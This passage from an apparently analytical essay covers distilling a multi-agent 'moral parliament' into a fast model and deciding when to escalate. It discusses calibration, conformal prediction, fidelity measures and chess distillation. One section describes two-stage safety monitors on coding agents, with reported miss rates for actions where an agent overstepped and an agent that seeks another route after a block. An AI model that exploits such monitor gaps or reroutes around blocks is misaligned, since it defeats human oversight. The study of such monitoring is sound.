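The obvious way to estimate *p* is from the fast model's confidence. A classifier outputs a probability with each answer. For a model that answers in words, the software can average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer or prompt the model to state its confidence.

Averaging token probabilities mostly measures the model's confidence in its wording. If the token that decides the verdict in a 50-token answer has a probability of 55%, and the other 49 average 98%, the overall average is 97%. Asking the model how confident it is does not work much better. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) cites evidence that models express too much confidence even when they are wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, and the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently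 predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

Even accurate confidence scores may be useless for choosing which cases to escalate. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its success rate, but these identical scores can't be used to identify the 5% of cases it gets wrong.

The most dangerous failure is high confidence on an unfamiliar case. Suppose a classifier has learned that deleting large folders is usually fine, and each gigabyte adds 0.5 to the log-odds that the parliament would permit deletion. The largest folder in training had 4 gigabytes, which gives a probability of 88%. The agent then finds a 20-gigabyte folder holding the only recordings of a court case. This gives log-odds of 10 and a probability of 99.9955%, just enough to pass the threshold for stakes of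 $1,000. The classifier is more confident because the folder is far larger than any it was trained on.

Lin and colleagues explain why a single model can't reveal this problem. Lack of knowledge shows up as disagreement among models that fit the training data equally well. With only one model, there is nothing to compare, so all its uncertainty looks like ambiguity in the question. A developer can train several students from different starting points, or give one student several small sets of extra weights, and escalate when their answers differ. This helps, but students trained on the same sessions may share the same gap and agree confidently on the wrong answer.

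The check for novelty shouldn't depend on the fast model's answer. The usual method is to turn each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the distance to the nearest training cases. The developer can set the threshold so that, say, 2% of ordinary cases count as novel. This check would probably catch the court recordings. It might miss a folder with the only pictures of a child who has died, because the description differs from that of an ordinary photo folder by one sentence. Training on pairs of cases that differ in one important detail would help. The check can also raise false alarms about routine requests in unusual languages, and translating requests before measuring would help with that.

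Predicted dissent comes from the student's separate output for each delegate. There is some evidence that it identifies cases where deliberation helps, since Zhu and colleagues found that debates improved accuracy more when the debaters began with more varied answers. But when novelty is high, the student may never have seen a similar case, so low predicted dissent means little.

Agreement among these signals can also be misleading. Two sources that are each 80% sure of the same answer would justify 94% confidence if their evidence were independent. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, found that combining two debaters' confidence this way gave too high a figure, because the debaters partly repeat the same evidence. They corrected this by multiplying the combined log-odds by a shrinkage factor fitted on separate questions.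 With a factor of one half, two sources at 80% still give 80%. Outputs that share most of one student's network probably need heavy shrinkage.

### Stakes and irreversibility

Software can calculate some stakes directly, such as the size of a payment or the number of people who will receive a message. For the rest, a model can rate the action. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic used a model to grade the harm of actions by Claude Code, its coding agent, from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Anthropic applied the scale to past sessions, but a developer could apply it before an action.

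A rating can fail because the rater doesn't notice what is at stake. An agent that sees a folder as wasted storage will describe it that way, and the rater may never learn that it contains family photographs. The description should therefore draw on the files and logs as well as the agent's summary.

Giving *L* a single value also brings back the problem of comparing moral theories. The delegates could instead rate mistakes against shared reference cases, as they do with options, and a case would be escalated if the delegates for any theory with at least, say, 5% credence rated a mistake as serious. Fanaticism matters less here than in a vote, since alarmist delegates can trigger a session but can't decide its outcome. They could still trigger one for every action, so the developer should limit the share of cases that each theory's delegates may escalate.

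To judge whether an action can be undone, the software can check for a backup, a version history or a period in which a payment can be recalled. These checks cover only technical reversibility, and an agent can't make someone forget a message they have read. Waiting can also be irreversible, as in the flood.

When an action really is reversible, the agent can act first and consult the parliament in the background. *L* then includes only what it takes to undo the action, plus any harm done in the meantime. Lin and colleagues make a related point about agents in general. Even if two situations are equally likely to end in failure, stepping in is worthwhile only in the one where it would change the outcome.

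### Models rarely admit a close call

Evidence from kidney allocation suggests that relying on the fast model to signal when it is undecided would be a poor substitute for these estimates. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models which of two patients should receive a single kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. People went against the majority in 17.3% of their answers, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the eight models.

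When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across most of the cases, but the models rarely did. Replacing the coin with "I need more information", or with a statement that the patients were too similar, made little difference. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old.

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller models on decisions by 132 people. The models began to flip coins, but apparently in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

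Those figures exaggerate the failure because the prompt described the patients but not the person whose choice the model had to predict. If 20% of people flip a coin on each case, a model that flips at random 20% of the time matches the population's rate exactly. Yet 80% of its flips fall where the person chose a patient, and it misses 80% of people's flips. A fairer test would compare how often people and models flip on each case. A parliament's developer would do better to train the student on how the delegates divided, then use software to check whether the division is close enough to matter.

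### Tests of selective debate

Researchers have tested escalation from a single model to a debate, though only on questions with known answers. In *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025), one model answered first. If its confidence was above a threshold, that answer stood. Otherwise, two more agents answered, all three revised their answers after reading the others', and the majority answer was used. A debated question took six model calls instead of one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 756 reasoning problems, including murder mysteries.

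| Model | Single answer | Debate on every question | Selective debate | Calls per question, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 | 44.6 | 45.5 | 1.50 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.1 | 48.5 | 53.7 | 1.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.8 | 57.3 | 57.1 | 1.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.3 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 1.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.8 | 58.7 | 59.4 | 1.28 |

Selective debate was about as accurate as full debate, or more accurate, and used 70% to 83% fewer calls. On a second set of 229 questions, it beat full debate for three of the five models.

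The savings are convincing, but debating the right questions can't explain all of the accuracy gains. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 1.02 calls per problem, which means it debated about three of the 756 problems. Yet it scored 1.5 points higher than with a single answer, a gain of about 11 problems. Something else, perhaps a difference in the prompts, must have improved the first answers.

*From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) provides clearer evidence about the effect of the debates themselves. Its system read pairs of statements from student essays and decided whether one supported the other, attacked it or did neither. A "manager" model estimated the probability of each label. When the highest probability was too low, two debaters argued for the two most likely labels and a judge decided.

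Debating all 2,407 pairs improved 249 predictions and made 236 worse, a net gain of 13. Debating only the 332 pairs (14%) on which the manager was no more than 70% confident improved 84 predictions and made 48 worse. If the same debates produced both sets of figures, then debating the other 2,075 pairs improved 165 predictions and made 188 worse. The escalation rule's *p* was then about 11% for the uncertain pairs and −1% for the rest. Holding a session on every case could therefore make decisions worse as well as slower.

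Raising the threshold from 70% to 75% increased the share of debated pairs from 14% to 48% and erased more than half of the gain in the overall score. Baba and Chudziak picked 70% after comparing thresholds on the same pairs they used for the final result, so the reported gain is probably somewhat inflated. They also didn't test whether their small lead over the best single model was statistically significant. A parliament's developer should choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it on another.

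### A guarantee from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones, built to include the right answer at a chosen rate. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, applied it to debates among three models in a method they call conformal social choice:

1. The models debate for four rounds, counting their initial answers as the first, and give a probability to every option.
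2. The software averages the three sets of probabilities.
3. On questions with known answers, it records how far the average probability of the right answer fell short of 1.
4. For a 95% guarantee with 99 such questions, it takes the 95th smallest shortfall as the limit.
5. On a new question, it keeps every option whose shortfall is within the limit.

If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, it passes them to a person. If none remain, a person reviews the whole question. In mathematics the final limit was 0.74, so an option needed a probability of at least 26% to stay in the set. In law the limit was 0.997, so even an option with a probability of 0.3% stayed, and the average set contained about seven of the ten options.

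The system therefore acted alone on 98.2% of mathematics questions, 52.6% of engineering questions and 6.2% of law questions. It was right on 90.0% of the law questions it settled before the last round. Stopping as soon as the models agreed gave 67.9% accuracy, because they often agreed on a wrong answer.

By the end of the debates, the models had agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to 586 questions. The method flagged 81.9% of these for review, along with 31.9% of the 3,434 unanimous answers that were right. In some subjects, it did little to distinguish wrong agreements from right ones. In law it flagged 97.5% of the wrong agreements but also 95.9% of the right ones, while in mathematics it flagged only 11.4% of the wrong ones. A much simpler rule, which flagged an answer whenever the top option's average probability was below 95%, did almost as well overall, flagging 79.4% of the wrong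 agreements and 26.8% of the right ones.

Conformal prediction adds the guarantee, which has three limits. First, it is an average over all questions. If emergencies made up 1% of cases, a system could miss every one and still reach 95% coverage by covering 96% of the others. Second, it applies at a round chosen in advance, not at whichever round first produces a clear answer. Third, it assumes exchangeability, roughly that new cases come from the same mix as the calibration cases. Unfamiliar cases break that assumption, and they are the cases where a parliament most needs the guarantee.

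Moral cases have no agreed correct answers, but a developer could calibrate the fast model against the parliament's verdicts. Parliament sessions on 500 cases kept out of training would cost $25. For similar cases, the fast model could then produce sets of possible verdicts that include the parliament's verdict at least 95% of the time, and convene the live parliament whenever a set has more than one option. The guarantee would cover only agreement with the parliament, which could itself be wrong. Wang and colleagues put their check after the debate to decide when to call a person, and a parliament could add a second check there too.

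### Two-stage checks already in use

AI companies already run quick filters backed by slower reasoning. Anthropic describes one in Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the agent work without asking a person to approve each step. A classifier checks every action before it runs. It first outputs a single token to block or allow the action, and reasons at length only if it chooses to block. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's messages. A parliament could likewise give its delegates the record of what happened instead of the agent's case for acting.

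The first stage is designed to flag too much, and the second clears most false alarms. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports that the whole process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real requests. It missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent overstepped, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks. The 17% represents only nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. People also make mistakes, and Anthropic's research suggests that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions than manual approval.

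When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to do the task. The Decoder reports that control returns to a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. A parliament could use a similar limit, since an agent that keeps proposing actions the delegates reject has probably misunderstood its task.

OpenAI's *introducing gpt oss safeguard* describes a system that divides the work by subject. Small classifiers flag content about sensitive subjects such as biology and self-harm, and are tuned to miss very little, even if that means more false alarms. A reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then reviews the flagged content against a detailed written policy. Safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches, so even a selective second stage can use a lot of it.

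OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still classify content better than gpt-oss-safeguard, the published reasoning model based on Safety Reasoner. This result favours training a fast model. The 20,000 sessions in the earlier cost example are about that scale, though content labels are probably more consistent than moral verdicts.

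These systems show that two-stage checks are practical at scale. In both, however, the second stage is a single model applying set criteria, without delegates, credences or bargaining. Their first stage looks for danger or a sensitive subject, while a parliament's first stage would also have to find cases that are unfamiliar or that divide the theories. The second stage also can't correct cases that the first stage misses. If the first stage catches 90% of the cases that need attention and the second handles 95% of those correctly, the system handles 85.5% of all the cases that need attention correctly, and a better second stage could raise that to 90% at most.

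### While the parliament sits

An agent that escalates should take a holding action while it waits, meaning a step that prevents harm and that it can easily reverse. For example, it can lock the photo folder against deletion, save an email as a draft or mark a payment as pending.

Doing nothing isn't always the safest choice, and moral theories disagree about how to judge it. A utilitarian delegate may regard a harmful delay as no better than a harmful act. The developer should therefore convene the parliament in advance to choose a holding action for each common type of decision.

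A good holding action can make a session worthwhile. In the flood, the session would avert an expected loss of $20, so escalation makes sense only if the delay harm falls from $5,000 to less than $19.95. Closing the tenant's valve halfway wouldn't reduce the harm that much, but closing it fully for one minute might, if the tenant can easily do without water that long. The parliament would then decide whether to keep it closed.

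The same calculation sets a time limit. If waiting costs $1 a second and the stakes are $1,000, a session is worth holding only if it takes less than about 20 seconds. The example session from the cost estimates meets this limit if the delegates speak simultaneously (15 seconds) but not if they speak in turn (75 seconds).

The parliament should have a usable result whenever the time limit arrives. Delegates can score the known options before the first speech and new proposals as they appear. If time runs out, the software takes the latest proposal that every delegate rates above what that delegate could expect without a deal. In the photographs case, the archive meets this test as soon as the virtue ethicist proposes it and the others have scored it. If no proposal qualifies, the agent can keep the holding action in place and call a person. The delegates' first votes should be the last resort,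 because they leave out any compromise.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that short sessions may work nearly as well as long ones. In physics, their method could settle 47.8% of questions from the models' first answers, 81.8% after one round of discussion and 87.2% after three. In engineering, answers settled in the first two rounds were about 97% accurate. Those settled in the last round were 70% accurate, but there were only about ten of them. Late agreement on a factual question may mean that one model gave in to the others. A moral compromise can take longer for better reasons, so the developer should check the delegates' scores before distrusting a late one.

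Many agents may also face the same new situation at once, for example after a software update changes how file permissions work. A thousand separate sessions would cost $50 and might reach conflicting verdicts. The software should detect the repeats and hold one session for all of them.

### After the verdict

Once a session ends, the agent acts on the verdict, and the developer stores the verdict with the votes and scores. Other agents can immediately look it up as a precedent, so the developer can wait for enough new verdicts to accumulate before retraining.

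Adding one verdict to 20,000 others will hardly affect the student. The developer can write 40 variations of the new case, changing details that should matter and details that shouldn't, and hold sessions on them for $2. The student then has a pattern to learn instead of a single exception. Like the original data, the new training set needs plenty of ordinary cases.

Before retraining, the developer should check the verdict by repeating the session with a new speaking order and wording and having a person read the result. This check matters more than it did for the original data because, once the case is in the training set, similar cases no longer count as novel, and the policy would keep applying a bad verdict to them without another session.

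The developer should test the retrained model on cases it used to answer correctly, since learning a new exception can change its other answers. If too many have changed, the developer should keep the previous version in use. If the new verdict conflicts with earlier ones on similar cases, the parliament should reconsider those cases, because the delegates may have noticed something in the new session that they had overlooked before.

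The escalation thresholds also need to be rechecked, because they depend on how the old model expressed confidence. A conformal guarantee, for instance, no longer holds once the model changes. Session records can help because they show how often the parliament overturned the fast model. If it did so in 2 of 100 sessions on payments, *p* for escalated payments is roughly 2%. If it did so in none of the 100, *p* could still be as high as 3%. The records contain only escalated cases, though, so the developer should also send the parliament a small random sample of the decisions that the fast model made alone.

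This cycle of verdicts and retraining is slower than editing a written policy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* notes that Safety Reasoner lets OpenAI update its safety policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. A parliament's developer can get some of that speed by writing an urgent verdict as a temporary rule, such as "never delete a former employee's personal files". The developer can remove the rule once the retrained model handles those cases correctly.

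## Measuring what the fast model loses

After each round of retraining, the developer needs to know whether the new fast model is closer to the parliament than the old one. Its answers can look sensible even if it isn't. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distinguish fidelity, which is how closely a student model matches its teacher, from generalization, which is how well the student does its task. A chess program that beats its teacher is plainly an improvement. A student that departs from a moral parliament might also be an improvement, but the developer has no answer key to check this against, so they have to measure fidelity directly.

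### Five measures

The simplest measure is agreement with the verdict:

agreement = cases where the student picks the parliament's verdict / all test cases

A student can do well on this and still misjudge how divided the delegates were. If *p* is an option's share of the vote and *q* is the share the student predicts, the usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the options and averaged over the cases:

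divergence = Σ p × log(p / q)

Suppose the delegates split 60–40. A student that predicts 55–45 has a divergence of 0.005, and one that predicts 90–10 has a divergence of 0.31, though both predict the right winner. The divergence becomes infinite if the student assigns zero probability to an option that received votes. The plain difference in shares is therefore worth reporting too. It is 5 points for the first student and 30 for the second.

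Some wrong choices are also much worse than others. For each theory, the developer can average what the student's choices lose on that theory's own scale:

loss to a theory = average of (its score for the parliament's verdict − its score for the student's choice)

In the photographs case, the parliament chose to archive the folder. The two possible mistakes hurt different theories.

| Student's choice | Loss to the utilitarian | Loss to the Kantian | Loss to the virtue ethicist |
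|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Delete now | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Each theory's losses have to be reported separately, because adding them together would put the theories on a common scale. If the Kantian consistently loses over many cases, the student has in effect taken away some of the Kantian's seats. The losses should be averaged over the whole mix of cases, because delegates who traded votes accepted losses on some cases in return for gains on others.

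Consistency is the share of cases that get the same answer under two different wordings. Wording also affects the parliament's answers, so the fast model's consistency is best compared with the parliament's. A classifier that blocks everything is perfectly consistent, so consistency means little without the agreement figure.

Finally, the developer should measure agreement on the cases that the fast model keeps, because a live session decides the rest:

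agreement on kept cases = kept cases where the student matches the parliament / all kept cases

A model can push this figure up by keeping only the easiest cases, so the share it escalates belongs next to it.

Research on fidelity in language models has mostly compared next-token predictions, whereas *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) compares complete responses. The two measures can differ greatly. If a student has a 99% chance of matching its teacher on each token, it reproduces a 50-token answer exactly only about 61% of the time. Many of the other answers will express the same verdict in different words, so when a student answers in words, the developer should extract the verdict from each full answer and compare those.

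If predicted dissent helps to trigger escalation, the accuracy of that prediction needs its own test. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trained students to predict how widely a model's answers to trivia questions would vary, then checked whether the students ranked 1,000 questions by uncertainty in the same order as the teacher. For Qwen3-4B, the rank correlation was close to zero, and the student was correspondingly poor at detecting false answers. A parliament's developer can compute the same correlation between predicted and actual dissent.

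### The parliament's agreement with itself

No student can reliably match a parliament whose verdict on the same case varies between sessions. Suppose each session independently has a 90% chance of returning a case's usual verdict and a 10% chance of returning the only alternative. Two sessions then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A student that always gives the usual verdict agrees with a single session more often, 90% of the time.

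In a fairer test, the developer runs six parliament sessions on each test case. The developer takes the majority verdict of the first five and compares both the student's verdict and the sixth session's verdict with it. In the example, the sixth session matches the majority about 89% of the time. A student that also reaches 89% matches the parliament's usual verdict as often as a live session would.

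A student and a session with equal scores can still carry different risks. A session departs from the majority partly at random, while a student makes the same mistake every time a similar case comes up, and if a thousand agents share the student, they all make it.

High agreement may also have little to do with the training. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% and 95% models can agree on at most 60% of questions, while the 75% and 95% models must agree on at least 70%, even though neither was distilled from the other. To control for this, they compare the student with one that learned from a different teacher. In their experiments, such students often matched the first teacher nearly as well as its own student did.

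The developer can use a parliament's recorded scores to recalculate the training verdicts with different credences, then train a control student on them. If the control agrees with the real parliament almost as often as the real student does, the test cases mostly measure common sense. An untrained model is a useful second control. If it already agrees with the parliament on 90% of cases and the trained student agrees on 95%, training has only halved the disagreement.

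### An average that hides the hard cases

Suppose 90% of an agent's cases are routine and 10% are hard. The student agrees with the parliament on 99% of the routine cases and 59% of the hard ones:

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%

On the hard cases, which are the reason for having a parliament, the fast model scores 59%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The total looks excellent despite this.

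Escalation solves this only if it catches the hard cases. If it catches half of them, and the student does as badly on the missed half as on hard cases overall, agreement on the cases the student keeps rises to 97%. But the missed hard cases, about 5% of those kept, account for more than two thirds of the remaining disagreements.

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, gives a general formula for this kind of hidden loss. For a capability *c*, it is the average difference between teacher T and student S on a set of cases *D* where that capability matters:

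loss in c = average over D of the distance between T's and S's behaviour

For a parliament, *c* could be the treatment of minorities, *D* could be the cases where the first votes were close, and the distance could be the difference in vote shares. Wang cites a test of distilled code models that found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that did not show up in accuracy scores. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that distillation can also alter a model's fairness and social biases without this showing in standard performance scores.

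### Where the losses come from

A low score doesn't tell the developer what to fix. A few comparisons narrow it down:

- If the student disagrees with the parliament on its own training cases, it is too small, or the training procedure failed to find a good solution. Noise in the verdicts can look similar, so the developer should make this comparison with majority verdicts.
- If it matches on the training cases but not on fresh ones of the same kind, it has seen too few cases.
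- If it matches on fresh cases but not in use, the cases have changed.
- If two cases look identical to the student but the parliament reliably decides them differently, the student's input leaves out something that matters.
- If it matches everywhere and thoughtful people still object to its decisions, the fault may lie with the parliament.

The obvious remedies repair only some of these.

| Source of loss | More data | Larger student | Escalation |
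|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty parliament | No, unless better sessions produce it | No, and it may copy the faults more closely | No, because the same parliament decides |
| Too few cases | Yes | Rarely | Yes, if the novelty check works |
| Student too small | Rarely | Yes | Partly |
| Poor optimisation | Not reliably | Not reliably | Partly |
| Distribution shift | Only with cases from the new setting | Rarely | Yes, if the software notices the shift |
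| Discarded information | No | No | Only if the live session gets the missing facts |

Optimisation is the least intuitive row. In 2021, Stanton and colleagues showed that a student often fails to copy its teacher even with enough data and capacity, which researchers had assumed would be sufficient. On handwritten digits, a small network matched a teacher of the same design more than 99% of the time. On a harder task, sorting images into 100 classes, a student built exactly like its teacher agreed with it on fewer than 80% of new images, even with many artificial images added to the training data.

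The student could have matched its teacher perfectly by using the same weights, but ordinary training didn't find them. In a simplified version of the experiment, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the images it had trained on, and training it about 17 times longer raised this to 83%. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when the student's weights started three eighths of the way from random values to the teacher's. More data improved agreement on new images, but it made a perfect match harder to find and lowered agreement on the training images.

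Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that closer agreement went with larger gains when data was scarce, but agreement still never reached 100%. In *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026), larger students gained more accuracy from distillation, but teacher-student agreement was about the same for all four pairs tested. A developer who uses a larger student may therefore get better answers but not a closer copy. These students were image classifiers, whereas a parliament's student would normally start from a capable language model. Starting from the model that plays the delegates might avoid some of the difficulty, but nobody seems to have tried this with a parliament.

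Closer copying isn't always good either. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) trained a tiny text model to copy a larger one and found that the extra agreement was strongly concentrated on the teacher's wrong predictions. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) found more encouraging results with students that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions in physics experiments. Distillation removed many more mistakes than it added, but it pulled the student toward the teacher's mistakes in cases where a student trained without a teacher would have done better than the teacher.

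A parliament's developer can't count those mistakes as physicists can, because the developer doesn't know the right labels. This is a strong reason to check the sessions for bias before trying to raise fidelity.

### Chess without search

Chess shows most clearly what a fast copy of a slow procedure keeps and loses. A chess engine such as Stockfish searches through many possible continuations before it moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict Stockfish's score for each legal move. The network then played the move with the highest predicted score, without searching.

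The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people online, but only 2299 in a tournament among engines, where its teacher rated 2711. That gap predicts that the network would take about 9% of the points in games against its teacher. A developer who tested the network only against people would have thought it an almost perfect copy of its teacher.

Agreement alone would have been misleading in the other direction, by understating the network's skill. A small version of the network chose Stockfish's top move in only 63% of positions, yet it solved 83% of puzzles that require a sequence of correct moves. Presumably many of its disagreements with Stockfish were between moves of nearly equal value. This is a good reason to measure the loss to each theory as well as count mismatches.

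The training target mattered too. Networks that learned scores for all the legal moves solved 83% of the puzzles, compared with 66% for networks that learned only the best move. Ruoss and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the amount of training data, since a typical position has about 30 moves to score but only one best move. A parliament gets the same benefit from recording each delegate's score for every option.

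Two of the network's failures came from information its designers had left out. Its input included the current board but not the earlier moves, so it couldn't detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. The training data also scored every forced win at 100%, so the network couldn't distinguish a win in three moves from a win in five, and it sometimes switched between winning plans and failed to win. Ruoss and colleagues fixed both problems mostly with extra software, and used Stockfish itself to settle some won positions.

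A model distilled from a parliament could fail in much the same ways. If it sees one request at a time, it can't account for the four times the agent has already imposed on the same employee that week. It also can't learn which acceptable option the delegates prefer if they give every such option a score of 1. More examples of the same kind won't fix either problem.

Searchless chess has since improved, so better design can recover some of what a first attempt loses. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, matched earlier grandmaster-level networks with a thirtieth of the computation by changing how the network represents positions. The network examined in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) also plays at grandmaster level without search.

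Chess is still a very favourable case, because its rules never change and Ruoss and colleagues had 15.3 billion scored moves to train on. A parliament of five theories that scores three options per case produces only 300,000 scores from 20,000 cases.

### Judging is easier to distil than searching

How well a procedure distils also depends on the kind of reasoning it uses. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2, now an old model, answer questions with several slow methods, then trained it to give the final answers directly.

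In the method closest to a parliament, the model compares two chatbot answers by listing criteria, scoring both answers on each criterion separately and combining the scores. This took about 2,100 tokens per comparison and matched people's preferences 49% of the time. The distilled version wrote four tokens and matched them 58% of the time. Swapping the order of the two answers changed its choice in 12% of comparisons, down from 30%.

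That is a good sign for a student that has to judge options it is given. But part of the gain came from the data, because Yu and colleagues trained only on comparisons where the slow method chose the same answer in both orders. Applied to a parliament, this filter would remove many of the close cases.

The experiments also measured agreement with people rather than with the slow method. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of words, the student was right 98% of the time and the slow method 44.5%, so the student can have matched a single run of the slow method on at most 46.5% of the puzzles. This is an improvement when the puzzles have known answers, but in a moral parliament the same numbers would mean that the student disagreed with most of the verdicts.

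On school mathematics, step-by-step reasoning gave 53% correct answers, while the student that had to answer immediately got 7%. Newer methods do far better. *CODI* (2025) matched written reasoning on the same set of problems by having the model reason in internal vectors instead of words. *Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) trained a model without its private reasoning to imitate a copy that had access to it. The trained model scored about 92%, compared with 94% for the full version, and wrote an eighth as many tokens.

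The second result is less dramatic than it looks. The student still wrote nearly 300 tokens per problem, which leaves room for intermediate reasoning, compared with 18 for Yu and colleagues' student. It had also scored 86% before any distillation.

Kalwar and colleagues also tested graph colouring, where the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Their student solved 12% of the problems with its reasoning removed entirely, compared with 92% for the teacher. Students that kept part of the reasoning did slightly better than the teacher and wrote roughly half to two thirds as many tokens.

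Finding a compromise is more like graph colouring than comparing two answers, because the proposal has to satisfy several theories at once, and a change that satisfies one can make it unacceptable under another. If the analogy holds, a fast model should be fairly reliable at choosing among known options and much less reliable at inventing an archive plan in a few tokens. The developer could let it reason briefly when time allows, or give it compromises from earlier sessions to choose from.

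In the same experiment, Kalwar and colleagues trained another model on only the problems and their final answers. It solved 89% of graphs like those in its training data, but only 11% and 26% of the graphs in two harder sets. It got no school mathematics problems right because it kept writing until it ran out of tokens. Someone who tested it only on familiar graphs would have concluded that it had learned to colour graphs. The student models that Luo and colleagues trained on debates also gained less on unfamiliar tasks, though the drop was far smaller.

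### Noticing what matters

All these tests give the student a case that somebody has already written up. In deployment, an agent sees file names, logs and half-relevant emails, and has to notice that a moral question has come up. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar call this ability moral sensitivity and argue that most research doesn't test it.

A review covered 69 papers, published between 2020 and 2025, that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts. Only three tested whether a model could detect that more information was needed, and by the reviewers' assessment only one gave models a raw stream of information instead of a neatly prepared case. The reviewers compare using prepared cases to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the rest.

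*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with a group of ordinary people on five tasks: identifying the morally relevant facts in short stories, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching a conclusion and listing what else they would want to know. Nearly 600 other people then compared the responses in pairs without knowing who had written them. On 12 stories from published research, every model did at least as well as the human group on all five tasks.

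The second experiment used 12 new stories, with less morally loaded language and the relevant facts mixed in with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models were now significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell furthest on that task, from winning an estimated 53% of comparisons with human responses in the first experiment to about 41% in the second, based on its fitted scores.

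The differences are modest, and all six models are old. The comparison also favoured people, because Kilov and colleagues compared the best of several human responses to each story with the models' first responses. Professional philosophers did no better than the general public, which could mean that the raters weren't very good at recognising moral skill. Still, the reversal suggests that scores on tidy cases overstate how well models will do on messy ones.

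A distilled parliament is especially prone to this problem because the delegates debated a clear description that mentioned the photographs. The student may never have had to find them in a list of 4,000 files. Escalation doesn't help if the student classifies the files as wasted storage, because the case then looks routine. The developer should test the student on the raw records behind some of the cases, with one important fact buried among irrelevant ones. If removing that fact changes the parliament's verdict, it should also change the student's.

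Snoswell and colleagues also doubt that matching a fixed set of answers is the right goal. Because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, they would rather look for verdicts within an acceptable range, adequate reasons, consistency across similar cases, and reasonable mistakes. A developer who has chosen credences carefully will want more than a verdict within an acceptable range, but it is useful to separate reasonable mistakes from unreasonable ones. An agreement score penalizes the student equally for leaving the photographs alone, a mistake that a Kantian would defend, and for moving them to a public folder, a mistake that no delegate would defend.

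### Whether the reasons can be recovered

Someone whose files an agent has deleted may reasonably want to know why. The obvious objection to a fast model is that it gives only a verdict, however accurate, while a parliament also produces a debate that can be consulted for the reasons. Defenders can reply that a language model can reconstruct the reasons afterwards, or that the developer can run a parliament session if anyone complains.

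Reconstruction is the weaker part of the reply, because a language model can write a plausible defence of nearly any decision, and that defence need not reflect what produced the decision. None of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested whether a model's verdicts were actually based on its justifications. Kalwar and colleagues cite research showing that even the reasoning a model writes before its answer can be wrong when the answer is right, so a written explanation is poor evidence of what produced an answer.

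A developer can at least test a reconstructed reason. If the explanation for blocking a deletion is that the photographs are personal, the developer can replace them with stock images and run the case again. If the student still blocks the deletion, the explanation was false or incomplete. The test also shows whether the explanation helps people predict the student's next decision, which is much of why reasons are valuable to them.

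Holding a session later produces a genuine debate, but the debate explains the parliament's decision rather than the student's. If the two agree, the session shows that the decision was defensible, though the student may have reached it because of the folder's size. If they disagree, the session provides no reasons for what the agent did.

Disagreements between the student and the parliament will be common among complaints even if they are rare overall. Suppose the student departs from the parliament in 5% of decisions, and people contest 20% of those and 1% of the rest. Then 1% of all decisions are contested departures and 0.95% are contested matches, so the later session would reject the student's decision in about half of the complaints. The later session works well as an appeal, which can reverse a decision or lead to compensation, but it doesn't work as an explanation and comes too late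 for an irreversible act.

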